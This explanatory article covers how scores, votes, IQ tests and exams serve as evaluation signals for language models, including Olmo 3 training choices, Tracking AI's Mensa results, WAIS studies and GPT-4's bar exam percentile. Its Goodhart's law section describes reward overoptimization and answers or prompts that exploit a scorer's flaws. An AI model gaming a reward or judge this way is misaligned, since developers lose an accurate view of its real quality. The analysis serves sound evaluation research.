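# IQ tests, university examinations and human votes as evaluation signals for language models

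## How a score becomes feedback for a language model

An evaluation signal is any score, pass-or-fail result, vote or ranking that indicates how good a language model's output is. Developers need such signals to find out whether a new version of a model is better than the last, and to train the next one. People already produce many of these signals for other purposes. Psychologists give IQ tests, universities and licensing boards set examinations, websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated visitors, and forum users vote on each other's posts. Companies also pay people to compare or mark answers.

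### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces a sentence, an essay or a computer program. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

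Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model has learned a lot from the text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

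Post-training turns a base model into one that answers questions. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on questions with good answers. Preference tuning shifts it towards answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. In reinforcement learning generally, the model produces answers without a sample answer to copy, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

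### The improvement loop

A developer repeatedly changes something about a language model, such as the data, the training method or a setting, then runs the changed model on a fixed set of prompts and scores the outputs. The developer keeps the change if the score is better than the unchanged model's.

Most companies publish little about how they run this loop, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents nearly every step of building a family of open models. The team repeatedly had to decide whether a new dataset belonged in "midtraining", a late stage of base-model training. To test a dataset, they usually mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a partly finished model on the mixture, and compared the result with the same model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They needed this control run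 because any further training changes the scores. For mathematics, they considered 25 data sources in 80 such runs. They added promising datasets to a full mixture of 100 billion tokens, which they tested as a whole in five rounds. Between the first round and the fifth, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 and the mathematics score from 47.4 to 57.1.

It is rarely obvious whether to keep a change. One dataset of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 22.4 to 21.2. The team kept the dataset, a decision that depends on a view of what the model is for and can't be made from scores alone.

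### Three places where a signal can enter

Scores can be used earliest on the training data, to rate the text a model will learn from before it has written anything. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to recognise good text, using explanations and chat conversations as positive examples and ordinary web text as negative ones, and scored its whole pool of web pages. In one illustrated case, the team discarded the lowest 40% and repeated the top 5% seven times. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that FineWeb-Edu, a web collection filtered for educational value, improved results over unfiltered text by 12% on MMLU and by 24% on ARC, a science question set.

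In selection, which comes later, the developer trains several versions of a model and uses a signal to choose between them, without training on that signal. To instruction-tune its larger model, the Olmo team trained versions at four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming the candidates. The team also informally asked the candidates a series of questions, which it calls "vibe-tests".

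A reward is a score that training uses to change the model so that it earns more reward. In Olmo 3's mathematics training, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team therefore removed problems from its smaller model's training set if that model already solved them more than 62.5% of the time.

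### Comparisons instead of marks

The signal is often a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one was judged better. A model can learn more from the contrast than from the better answer alone, as an experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows. They took the better answers from Qwen 3 32B, a fairly strong model, and the worse ones from a related model about a fiftieth of its size, assuming that the larger model's answers were better. Training their own model to imitate the better answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it to prefer those answers over the worse ones raised the average to 72.9.

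The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a score s and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one side wins:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. The same formula also lets us estimate the difference from votes. If A has won 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. This method turns votes into a ranking, and developers also commonly use it to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer.

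### Six questions to ask of a signal

Six questions apply to any of these signals: what it measures, how noisy it is, how much room it leaves for higher scores, how easily it can be gamed, what it costs and how long it takes.

A signal's validity is how far its score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model calculates with awkward numbers. The paper also reviews 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Of these, 38.2% reused tasks from human exams or other existing material, and only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity.

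Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and noise reduces it. For an exam that marks n questions right or wrong, the standard error of a score s is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. A model that gets 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. Two models near that level must differ by about 11 points before chance is an unlikely explanation by the usual 95% standard. With 10,000 questions, the threshold falls to about 1.1 points. These thresholds treat the two scores as independent, and comparing the models question by question usually lowers them. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many published leads may be due to chance.

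A test is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. By this definition, 29 is probably too many, because the paper's index measures how closely the top five models' scores cluster, even when those scores are low. Larger tests tended to be less saturated. Older tests were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though the sample included only four private benchmarks. Saturation can also be good news, because if the test was valid, the models can now do the task.

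Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is the crudest way to game a test, though it is usually unintentional. The Olmo team searched its midtraining data for overlaps with its benchmarks and found entire test sets inside popular public datasets. Removing them lowered some scores substantially, including those on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. All of GSM8K had leaked, yet the model did better on it after the clean-up, apparently because the leaked copies used a different format from the test. Contamination is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it does not show how far off the score is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

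Cost and time limit how often a developer can train, evaluate and revise a model. Training and evaluating Olmo 3's larger reasoning model took about 56 days on as many as 1,024 graphics processors, which the team prices at $2.75 million. Developers can't repeat that for every idea, so they test ideas on small models, which score at chance on hard exams. To get a finer signal, the team measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, whether or not the model would have produced it. Yang and colleagues argue that human judgement becomes more expensive as the work demands experts, and less informative as models approach the level of the people judging them.

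### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to benchmarks and argues that once developers optimize for a benchmark, its scores increasingly reflect that optimization.

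In the mildest case, the highest score is partly luck. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and a developer picks the version with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the real share of that version's lead is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half the lead is real. Picking the top scorer still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores.

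Optimizing answers for a score can make them worse when the score has flaws that an answer can exploit. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. They then optimized answers against these other models. As optimization continued, their scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and "best-of-n", which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

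Best-of-n, which chooses between answers, and selection, which chooses between versions of a model, can only pick from what already exists. For best-of-n, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers depart from the model's usual ones, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is about 5.9 for a thousand draws and only about 10 for sixty thousand. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model produced by the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

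Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the scorer. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers will get one with the trick about 0.16% of the time, however often they repeat the process. If the developer instead uses the score as a reward in training, each rewarded use of the trick makes the model more likely to use it again, so the trick appears more often and earns more reward. Training on a score is therefore more likely to exploit the scorer's flaws than selecting by it. Picking one of four finished versions of a model uses at most two bits of information from the scores, whereas training uses the score of every answer.

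*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, at 49% each, and reasonably acceptable (0.9 and 0.6). The third is rare, at 2%, and poor (0.4), but a superficial feature gives it the highest reward. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and a larger λ keeps the probabilities closer to their original values, and then rescales. The poor answer starts 24.5 times rarer than the best one, so it becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by more than about 3.2λ. The reward would have looked fine before training because it ranked the two common answers correctly.

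More optimization pressure does not always produce a worse result. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true quality than best-of-n did before it declined. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme quality, optimization stays useful; if the reverse is true, it can become useless or harmful. Optimizing for a score can also mislead when no weights change. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a revised prompt that raised the pass rate from an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Bean and colleagues argue that when a whole field keeps the methods that do well on one benchmark, the effect over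 time is much like contamination.

### One exam as measure and target

MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems, has served both as a measurement and as a source of training material. A program checks a model's answers to the test questions, and the percentage correct can be compared with other models' scores. MATH also comes with 7,500 training problems. To raise the MATH score, the Olmo team generated 100 similar problems from each of these, with solutions written as computer code and as conversation. Training on this material, mixed half and half with web text, raised the score by 13.2 points.

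That could happen without any test questions leaking, and some of the gain is surely skill, since the GSM8K score also rose by 13.9 points. Both figures compare the model with itself before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from more training of any kind. To avoid fooling itself, the team set aside four benchmarks and did not run them until after release. One of them, DeepMind Math, allows a rough check. Between the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, the MATH score rose from 19.1 to 40.0, and the DeepMind Math score from 16.2 to 23.7. The two tests have different scales and the models differ in much besides this dataset, but the pattern is what we would expect if the model had learned real mathematics and scores on the targeted exam exaggerated how much.

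## How IQ tests are given to language models and scored

An IQ score shows where a person ranks among other people, whereas a score on the MATH problems is a percentage of right answers. An IQ therefore depends on who those other people were as well as on the questions. To get an IQ for a language model, such as a score of 136 reported in a headline, testers give the model a test meant for people, count the right answers and look up the count in a table built from human results. Choices at each of these steps can change the result by tens of points.

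### From right answers to an IQ

The makers of an IQ test write a set of questions, called items, and try them on a norm group, a sample of people meant to resemble the population. In the simplest version, they calculate the group's average number of right answers and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results spread). They then express any later result as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and convert it:

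IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose the norm group averaged 20 right answers out of 35, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone who gets 27 right has a z-score of 1.4 and an IQ of 121. If the norm group had averaged 27, the same score would give an IQ of 100.

Human results roughly follow a bell curve, and test makers often adjust the conversion so that they do. Each IQ then corresponds to a share of the population who score higher. About 2.3% of people exceed an IQ of 130, which is a z of 2, and about 0.8% exceed 136, which is a z of 2.4. A norm group of 2,000 would include about 16 people above 136 and, on average, fewer than one above 150. With so few people to compare against, a score of 150 comes from extending the assumed curve.

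Professional tests also compare people with others of the same age. A language model has no age in this sense, so whoever scores it has to choose a comparison group.

### Matrices and the Wechsler scale

The psychologist John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938, and many later tests copy the format. Each item is a grid of figures with one missing, and the test taker picks the figure that completes the pattern. For example, the first row might show circles with one, two and three dots, and the second row squares with one, two and three dots. If the third row shows triangles with one and two dots and then a gap, the answer is a triangle with three dots. Harder items combine several rules, such as shapes that rotate while their colours alternate. Solving the puzzles requires no vocabulary and little schooling, so psychologists use them to see how people reason about unfamiliar problems.

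The matrix test that people most often give to language models comes from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on IQ tests. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* allows 25 minutes for 35 puzzles of increasing difficulty. Each right answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. The result is an IQ between 85 and 145, which Mensa Norway describes as an indication and not a substitute for a professional test.

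The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) is a professional test in which an examiner takes one person through a series of subtests, with tasks such as defining words, repeating digits or solving visual puzzles. The fourth edition, WAIS-IV, groups the subtests into four indexes: verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Index scores, like IQs, have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, while subtest scores have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

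Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a simple program to take IQ tests, and it scored near the human average on several of them, long before language models did.

### Tracking AI

Many of the IQ scores in news reports come from Maxim Lott's site, Tracking AI. Lott first showed models matrix puzzles as pictures, and every model failed. But GPT-4 sometimes gave sound reasoning about a picture it had misread, so the failures seemed partly due to poor vision. Lott therefore described all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words, aiming to be precise enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw them.

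In March 2024 Lott gave each model this version twice and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 13 of 35 questions right, which converts to an IQ of 85, the lowest that Mensa Norway reports. For weaker models, Lott extended the scale downwards at 3 IQ points per question. On the extended scale, picking answers at random gives an IQ of 63.5.

The Mensa puzzles are on the public web, so a model may have seen them in training. When OpenAI's o1 got 25 of them right in September 2024, as The Deep Dive reported in *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept it offline. The newsletter What's brewing in AI reported that o1 scored 120 on the public test and that every model did worse on the offline set, though o1 kept a large lead. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, scored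 136 on the public test and 116 offline. Both figures were averages of the latest seven runs.

Public scores kept rising. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 147, and in spring 2026 CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Offline scores rose more slowly. In July 2026 several versions of GPT-5.6 reached 136 offline, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). The previous highest offline score was 130, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the next models scored between about 117 and 123.

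The table also includes versions of the models that received the puzzles as images. Two of those scores come from Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026).

| Date | Model | Public test, in words | Public test, as images | Offline set, in words | Offline set, as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | too low to score | – | – |
| September 2024 | o1 | 120 | – | – | – |
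| 2025 | GPT-4o | 95 | 63 | 64 | – |
| April 2025 | o1 Pro | 122 | 86 | 107 | 97 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | – | 116 | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 135 | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | 145 | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | – | – | 136 | 136 |

GPT-4o scored 63 when given the test as images, which is what a random guesser would get. The score is therefore no evidence of reasoning, though a reader who takes the IQ scale at face value would think it showed very limited reasoning.

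o3 scored 20 points lower on the offline set than on the public test. The drop would show the effect of contamination if the two sets were equally hard, but reports disagree about whether they are. *AI took a huge leap in IQ* describes the offline set as designed to match the Mensa test, while CryptoSlate later called it harder. Tracking AI also had not explained how it converts right answers into IQs, as CryptoSlate complained in its o3 report. If the offline puzzles are harder and the conversion does not adjust for that, every model will lose points on them, whether or not it has seen the public ones.

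The drops also vary. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell by 9 points, from 106 to 97, while GPT-4o fell by 31. The image version of o1 Pro scored 11 points higher offline. A uniformly harder set would not produce that pattern, but contamination might, if models had learned from text about the public puzzles that did not help with the pictures. Lott's own drawings may also be easier for a model to process, and the differences are not large compared with the noise in the scores.

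The size of the offline set is uncertain. CryptoSlate put it at 100 questions, but the same article describes models choosing between four answers from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Those answers don't fit a matrix puzzle and probably come from a political quiz on the same site.

The rise from 116 to 136 in fifteen months is better evidence of progress than any result on the public test, because both scores come from unpublished puzzles. The evidence is still imperfect, because each run on a company's model sends the puzzles to that company's servers. A developer can also train on thousands of other matrix puzzles without seeing these, much as the Olmo team generated new problems in the style of MATH. Such training would teach a real skill, though perhaps a narrower one than the score suggests.

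### How far chance can move the score

On a 35-question test, a few lucky or unlucky answers noticeably change the score. For o1's score of 25 out of 35, the standard error is 7.6 percentage points, or about 2.7 questions.

At two known points on the conversion scale, 13 correct answers give an IQ of 85 and 25 give 120, so each question in between is worth about 2.9 IQ points. The standard error is therefore about 8 IQ points, and a 95% range around o1's score of 120 runs from roughly 105 to 135. More than a third of people score above 105, but only about 1% score above 135. If two models near this level took the test independently, their scores would have to differ by about 22 IQ points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

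Repeating the test removes only some of this noise. Averaging seven runs smooths out the variation in a model's answers fairly well. After o3's 136 in April 2025, Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) reported 135 in June and Electronics360 (2025) reported 133 in July, a total drift equivalent to one puzzle. But 35 puzzles are a small sample of all possible matrix puzzles. If a model handles rotation badly and the test happens to include six rotating figures, it may miss all six on every run, and averaging a hundred runs would give a very stable score with the same bias.

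Near the maximum score, the noise shrinks and the test has little room to measure higher ability. Extending the same conversion to a perfect 35 would give an IQ of about 149. GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 therefore suggests that it got nearly every puzzle right, and it lies above 145, where Mensa Norway's own scale stops. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* noted that GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok-4.20 Expert Mode were tied at 145 on one version of the ranking, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 141, a gap of little more than one puzzle. The article is about a different site, AI IQ, which also puts models on the human scale. It estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 131, so the two sites' scores for the same model differed by ten points in the same season.

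A developer could use the public test to detect a jump like the one from GPT-4's score of 85 to o1's 120. The test would be a poor way to choose between four versions of one model trained at different learning rates, because their results might differ by only one or two puzzles.

### Psychologists mark the Wechsler test

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of abilities than matrix puzzles cover by giving six models parts of the WAIS-IV. They turned the items into prompts using text or both text and images, and trained clinical psychologists marked the answers by the test's own rules. They left out tasks that require drawing or handling objects, so the results include no processing speed index or overall IQ.

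This part of the study tested six models from the 2024 generation: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On verbal comprehension, five of them scored between 136 and 145, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 114. On working memory, all six scored between 139 and the ceiling of 150. On perceptual reasoning, five scored between 50 and 58, below the 1st percentile of people, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81, at the 10th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the average person on Figure Weights, a puzzle about balancing scales, but all six models scored at the very bottom on Picture Completion, which asks what is missing from a picture.

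The plain average of GPT-4o's three indexes (141, 150 and 58) is 116. That looks like the score of a fairly bright person, and it is far from all three indexes. People's indexes also vary, but a gap of more than 80 points is far outside the normal range.

A model's memory score of 150 is mostly evidence that it can copy and sort accurately, because the digits stay in its prompt throughout the task. When a person takes the test, an examiner reads the digits aloud, and the person has to hold them in mind while repeating or reordering them. People would also do far better on this subtest if they could look at a written list.

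### A test with more room at the top

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built a second test, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, because the models' scores clustered at the top of the range on some subtests and at the bottom on others. It has 428 multiple-choice items in nine subtests modelled largely on the WAIS. Its memory tasks use strings of up to 1,600 digits or letters, compared with eight or nine in the WAIS. The scales puzzles use up to four scales instead of three and include fractions of shapes. The picture puzzles are new, so models cannot have learned the answers from published copies of the WAIS.

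Despite the name, an AIQ result is not an IQ. The benchmark has no human norm group, and its makers use an early model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the point of comparison. The results are percentages of right answers:

| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string of digits | 38.9 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
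| Balancing scales, in words | 46.2 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Balancing scales, as images | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 92.3 | 97.4 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 79.6 |

The team also tested OpenAI models from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 and found a similarly uneven pattern of progress in visual reasoning.

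Models have already used up much of the extra room for higher scores. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro answered every item on all four memory subtests correctly. Each of those subtests has only 18 items, though, so a model that is right 85% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on one. The paper reports a 95% range of 100% to 100% for these scores only because its method resamples the observed answers, none of which were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got two fewer of the 45 pattern completion items right than 3.0 Flash, a difference well within chance variation. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect the current items to be too easy to detect improvement in future models.

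Models scored near the maximum on the AIQ's vocabulary subtest from the start. The team chose mostly rare words to make it harder, but the models handled these as well as common ones, and even Gemini 1.5 Flash got 95.7%. That model had scored at the 9th percentile of people on the WAIS vocabulary subtest. The WAIS asks test takers to define words themselves, and a psychologist marks the answers, whereas the AIQ offers five definitions to choose from. The words also differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from the format.

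### Words, pictures and time limits

Describing a matrix in words changes the task. A person looking at the triangle with two dots has to notice that the number of dots matters and that, say, their exact position does not. Whoever writes "a triangle containing two dots" has already picked out the relevant features, which leaves the model to find the rule. But most people would probably find Lott's written version harder than the pictures, because they would have to rebuild each grid in their heads. The conversion table comes from people who saw the pictures, so it does not properly fit the written test.

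The scales puzzles in the AIQ allow a cleaner comparison of text and images, because both versions use the same underlying equations. An easy text item describes three yellow triangles balancing three purple crosses, and the model must work out what would balance one yellow triangle. The image version shows the scales in a picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 61.5% on the text version and 28.2% on the image version, where guessing would give about 20%. The gap was still about 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 items right in each version.

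Galatzer-Levy and colleagues see the slower progress on images as a sign of an architectural bias towards language, and suggest that more data and computing power may not be enough to overcome it. Their newest result makes that view hard to defend for this task, although the two scores are so close to the maximum that they could hide a remaining difference. The subtest on finding what is missing from a picture supports their argument better. Scores on it barely changed over three generations of Gemini and were still the lowest of the nine for 3.1 Pro, though they had risen from 53.1% to 79.6%.

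Abdelkarim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models an IQ test with 14 sections and also found that the models did better with text than with images. On Tracking AI's public test, o1 Pro scored 36 points lower with images than with text, GPT-5.2 Pro 12 points lower and GPT-5.4 Pro 5 points lower. Some of that narrowing is a ceiling effect, since the text scores had little room to rise. GPT-5.6 scored 136 with both text and images on the offline test, which is firmer evidence that the gap has mostly disappeared for the leading models on this kind of puzzle.

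The other difference from the human test is the time limit. Mensa Norway allows 25 minutes for 35 puzzles, or about 43 seconds each. Many people run out of time, and the puzzles they don't reach lower the scores used to set the IQ scale. A model without a time limit attempts every puzzle, which should raise its IQ relative to people who were timed. A reasoning model can also write out and check several possible rules before it answers. A limit in minutes would not make the comparison much fairer, because a model's speed depends largely on the hardware running it. A limit on tokens would be the same on any machine, but nobody knows how many tokens correspond to 43 seconds of human thought.

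## How language models sit university and professional examinations

Testing a language model on an examination is much like giving it an IQ test, but the scores are worked out differently. An IQ score compares the test-taker with a norm group that psychologists recruited for that purpose. Examinations have no such group, and boards usually report marks, grades or percentiles among the candidates who chose to sit them.

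OpenAI tested GPT-4 on about thirty exams when it released the model in 2023. GPT-4 is long outdated, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the procedure in enough detail to show how each step affects the score.

### From exam paper to percentile

The company used recent, publicly available official exams or practice exams from study books it bought. It obtained two versions of most multiple-choice sections. Staff tried prompts and settings on one version, then ran the model once on the other and reported that result, so they could not tune the method to the version used for the reported score.

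Each multiple-choice prompt began with solved questions from a similar exam, with an explanation before every answer. GPT-4 then wrote its own explanation for the new question and picked a letter. It had one attempt at each written question, and OpenAI did not experiment with the prompts for these because human experts took too long to mark each round. One or two contractors experienced in grading essays marked the answers that tested writing quality, and OpenAI marked the rest using the official public guidelines. If a written question included a diagram, staff described it in words. This may have helped GPT-4 much as Lott's written puzzles helped models that could not read the matrices.

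To combine the parts, OpenAI copied each exam's own arithmetic as closely as it could. The simplest case is the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American universities use for postgraduate admissions:

scaled score = 130 + 40 × share of right answers

GPT-4 got 33 of the 40 quantitative questions right, which gives a score of 163 out of 170. OpenAI used a published distribution of human scores to place this at about the 80th percentile. A score of 161 would have been at the 75th percentile and 165 at the 85th, so luck on two questions could have moved the result five percentile points in either direction.

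Some exams give much coarser results. Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, have only five grades. GPT-4 got the top grade in biology, but so did 15% of the students, so its percentile could be anywhere from the 85th to the 100th. OpenAI's chart shows the lower figure.

Finally, OpenAI checked the exam questions for overlap with the training data. It removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the pretraining text for them. If any of the three appeared, the question counted as contaminated. OpenAI rescored each exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the original and new scores.

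The search found no overlap for the bar exam, 39% for the LSAT (the American law school admission test) and 100% for the GRE's two essay tasks. Removing the matching questions seldom changed the score much and sometimes raised it. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the contaminated questions right and 84% of the clean ones. Perhaps the matching text tended to appear in harder types of question, since having read a question seems unlikely to lower a score. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, GPT-4 got 76% of the contaminated questions right and 60% of the clean ones. The search covered only the questions, not the answers, and would miss a lightly reworded question, so a result of 0% makes verbatim copying unlikely but does not rule out a close paraphrase.

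### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

American law graduates generally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise, and most states use the Uniform Bar Examination. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two longer practical tasks. Researchers at Casetext, a legal software company, and Stanford's CodeX centre ran the exam for OpenAI. GPT-4 got about 76% of the multiple-choice questions right, which converts to 158 points, and its written answers earned 140. The total of 298 was well above 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213.

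OpenAI put GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 at about the 90th percentile, and newspapers reported that the model had beaten 90% of aspiring lawyers. The company explained how it had calculated its other percentiles but gave no source for this one. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. The figure probably comes from Illinois, which released percentile charts for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

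New graduates normally sit the exam in July, and most February candidates have failed it before. At the Illinois sitting of February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters score lower on average, so the same score of 298 ranks higher in February than in July. On the Illinois chart for July 2018, it is at about the 68th percentile.

Even in July, roughly 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam. Nobody publishes a full distribution for first-time takers, but a bell curve gives a reasonable estimate. First-time takers average 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so the average total is about 287.6. The share of first-time takers who pass in New York implies a standard deviation of about 34. GPT-4's score is then

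z = (298 − 287.6)/34 ≈ 0.31

above the average, which is better than about 62% of first-time takers. On the same curve, about 30% of them score below 270 and fail. Leaving those out, GPT-4 did better than (62 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 46%, of the people who passed.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
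| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

All the percentiles in the table are estimates, and those for the written answers are the least certain. The markers compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland, without the official marking guides or the examiners' training. If their marks were nine points too high, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on the written half.

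GPT-4's score is 298 points in every row, but its rank ranges from the top tenth to slightly below the middle, depending on who else sat the exam. Law graduates need to pass and gain almost nothing from a higher mark, so the ranking of those who passed also partly reflects how much more they prepared than they needed to.

Percentiles are also a poor measure of progress between models. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam. Compared with first-time takers only, the gain was about 60 points, from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd. A developer comparing two versions of a model would learn more from the exam scores, which differed by 85 points, and from the separate results for the two halves of the exam, which show that GPT-4 had more room to improve in writing.

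### Tests inside universities

Commercial practice papers only approximate university assessments. Borges, Foroutan and Bayazit (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 real assessment questions from 50 courses at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. The text questions covered technical and natural sciences.

Two reports on the study gave different results for GPT-4. LeadDev's *ChatGPT can get an engineering degree. What do we do now?* (2024) reported that it answered about 66% of questions correctly, while the university's own summary, EPFL's *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), reported "up to 85%". The team tried eight ways of prompting the model. The 66% is the average across them, and the 85% is the share of questions for which at least one prompt produced a right answer. A student who can't tell which of the eight answers is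 right should expect a score closer to 66%. The 85% is encouraging for developers because it means that reinforcement learning would have right answers to reward on most questions.

Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented students in five modules of a psychology degree at the University of Reading. Candidates wrote short answers or an essay at home, unsupervised. The markers did not know about the experiment and failed to spot 94% of the AI scripts. On average, these scripts earned marks about half a degree class above those of real students, though real students did better in the final-year module.

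The University of Reading study avoids most of the problems with the bar exam comparison. The model and the students answered the same questions, and the same examiners marked their scripts with no reason to treat them differently. However, the study covers only one subject at one university, and some of the students may also have used AI.

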